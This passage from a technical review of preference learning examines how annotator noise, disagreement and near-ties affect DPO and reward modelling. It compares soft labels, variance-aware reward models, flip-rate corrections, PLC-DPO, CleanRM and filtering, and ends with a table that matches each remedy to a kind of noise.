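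A soft label records the share of annotators who prefer each response. If 60% prefer the first response, the loss is $0.6\,\ell(h) + 0.4\,\ell(-h)$, which is minimized at a margin of 0.41. Training on soft labels is the same as training on every vote separately with equal weight, so the benefit comes from having more votes and keeping the minority ones.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also starts from a preference probability for each pair, but treats that probability as uncertain. It argues that more data are unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in human preferences. This is true of lasting disagreement, but more data can resolve uncertainty caused by random errors that favor neither response.

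A Bradley–Terry reward model gives an evenly split pair a gap of zero, whether the annotators were indifferent or firmly divided. Some reward models therefore predict a variance as well as a mean. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, write the chance that the first response wins as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

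where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the average rewards, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations across judgments, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Preference pairs alone can't determine these quantities. Doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for individual responses, one for clearing a low bar and one for clearing a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, a response that clears them 84% and 50% of the time must have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the rates are 69% and 50%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. They prove that two bars are always enough, and report better reward models and better downstream results than other methods on four datasets with diverging preferences.

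The extra labels came from other reward models or from judges, however, so the learned variance may partly reflect those models' scores rather than disagreement between people. The formula also assumes that opinions of the two responses are independent, which is a poor assumption when the responses are nearly identical. People may disagree widely about an essay and still all prefer the copy without a factual error. If the two copies' scores differ by 1 on average and each has a standard deviation of 2, the formula predicts that only 64% of people will prefer the better copy.

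### Noise that varies by example

Flip rates can also differ from pair to pair, but they can't be determined from the labels alone. If the first response wins 60% of the time, the annotators may prefer it 60% of the time and make no mistakes, or they may prefer it 75% of the time and have a 30% flip rate. Separating preferences from flips requires other information.

Xu and colleagues use measurable features of the pair. Their method predicts each pair's flip rate from the lengths of the responses, their probabilities and the margin, then trains on

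$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\big]$$

where $\varepsilon_x$ is the predicted rate and $p$ is the model's probability for the observed label. A pair has no effect on training when $\varepsilon_x$ is 50%, and above that the update reverses direction. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels reversed, accuracy was 70.8%, far above the 47.7% for robust DPO. The simulation made this easier than it would be with real annotators, because a fixed rule based on such features decided which labels to reverse. Accuracy was actually higher with 40% of the labels reversed than with 10%.

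*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model being trained to assess each preference label. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, it compares each pair's margin with the recent average. A margin well above average counts as evidence for the label, one well below counts against it, and one near the average suggests a tie. The loss combines ordinary training, training with the label reversed, and a term that pulls the margin toward zero, each weighted by this evidence.

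As the researchers replaced more of the UltraFeedback pairs with equally scored pairs, from none to 30%, the method's advantage over DPO on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. On MultiPref, the average weight on "tie" was higher for pairs that most annotators called ties than for unanimous pairs, as it should be, but the difference was so small (0.100 versus 0.081) that the method hardly identifies near-ties.

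PLC-DPO also seems to overestimate the number of flipped labels. With 5% of the labels deliberately reversed, it put 26.5% of the weight on reversal. The original data surely contained some errors, but the method can also treat a correct label as suspect when its margin is positive but below average. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in simulations PLC-DPO found nearly every flip but also flagged 14% to 18% of the correct comparisons, while an alternative method flagged 28% to 37%. Reversing a correct label on an unusual pair teaches the model to keep its existing preference, which is especially harmful when the pair was supposed to change it.

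A small set of trusted labels provides evidence from outside the model. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept 5% of the training data clean and added noise to the rest. Their method looks for flip rates that make the corrected noisy labels match the clean ones on similar responses, then applies a correction like robust DPO's to each example. On HelpSteer, the resulting reward model explained 34.3% of the variation in the clean test labels, compared with 10.0% when all examples shared one flip rate. A model trained directly on the noisy labels did worse than always predicting the average.

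These labels rated single responses as good or bad, and the authors leave preference pairs to future work. Near-ties are a further problem with pairs, because even an expert's choice between equally good responses is random. A clean set of pairs would need tie labels or several expert votes.

### Filtering

The simplest remedy is to drop doubtful pairs. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, do this without a judge. They compute the average log probability per token of each response under the reference model and keep the pair only if

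$$\left|\frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right| \ge \delta$$

where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a pair can pass even if the model favors the rejected response. The filter therefore doesn't simply keep the labels that the model already agrees with.

On UltraFeedback, pairs that passed a higher threshold also had larger differences in GPT-4's quality scores, which supports the claim that the filter finds clear preferences. But UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, and pairing a strong model with a weak one could produce both a large probability gap and a large quality gap. The filter may therefore be detecting differences between models. Checking whether the pattern holds among pairs from the same two models would help settle this, as would reporting it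 separately for pairs where the reference model assigned the rejected response a higher probability.

Diwan and colleagues compared training on subsets of the data with training on the full dataset. The best subsets raised MT-Bench scores, on a ten-point scale, by 0.17 points for Mistral 7B (using 70% of the data) and by 0.40 and 0.14 points for two Llama models (using 31% and 57%). The comparison did not include random subsets of the same size, so some of the gain may have come from training on less data.

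The filter is a poor choice for same-model pairs. If the log probabilities of individual tokens varied independently around the same average with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the averages of two 200-token responses would have a standard deviation of only 0.1, and a threshold of 1 would remove practically every pair. Real responses vary more, but averaging over many tokens still removes most of the difference, even when one response is much better.

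Other filters look for labels that contradict those of similar examples. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an existing error-detection tool to estimate the share of wrong labels in five datasets. The estimates ranged from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 47.8% for SHP, with Anthropic's data at 39.0%. It's hard to believe that nearly half of SHP's labels are mistakes. The tool flags labels that are hard to predict, including those for close calls. The analysis also treats responses individually, so a good response that lost to a better one can look mislabeled.

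Dropping close pairs discards a larger share of the information in the data as a model improves. Suppose a weak model's responses to a prompt have quality scores with a standard deviation of 1, and a strong model's have a standard deviation of 0.3. If developers keep only pairs with a true quality gap of at least 1, they keep 48% of the weak model's pairs and 2% of the strong model's. For the strong model, the discarded pairs together hold about 89% of the information about how much annotators value quality, even though each holds little.

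Those fine distinctions may be most of what a strong model still has to learn. Low-variance prompts worked well in *AIR*, which is consistent with this, though the reason may instead be that their responses were good. A compromise is to drop pairs of near-identical responses, which carry almost no information, and collect more votes on close pairs whose responses differ in substance.

### Matching the remedy to the noise

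Obvious pairs and repeated labels help to show which assumption fits a dataset:

| What the labels show | Likely cause | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors even on obvious pairs, at a similar rate throughout | Random clicking or swapped labels | Robust DPO |
| Few errors on obvious pairs, but people change their answers on others | Close calls | Ordinary loss with ties, grades or several votes |
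| Errors concentrated in certain kinds of pair | Noise that depends on the example | Flip rates estimated with trusted labels |
| People repeat their own choices but disagree with each other | Lasting differences in preference | Soft labels, a predicted variance or separate reward models |
| Responses that are almost the same text | Little to learn from the pair | Tie label or removal |

For robust DPO, developers should measure the flip rate on obvious pairs, where Bradley–Terry randomness is negligible. If annotators click at random on a fifth of all pairs, they pick the worse response in half of those cases, so the flip rate is 10%. About 140 obvious pairs would be enough to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. The weights in the loss would then be 1.125 and −0.125. This correction is much milder than one that counts every label favoring the worse response as a flip.

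None of these remedies removes a bias that annotators share. If people prefer the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, robust DPO with a 20% flip rate increases the bias by treating the rate as 67%. Correcting this bias requires different data, such as pairs matched for length or labels from people who have learned to ignore length.
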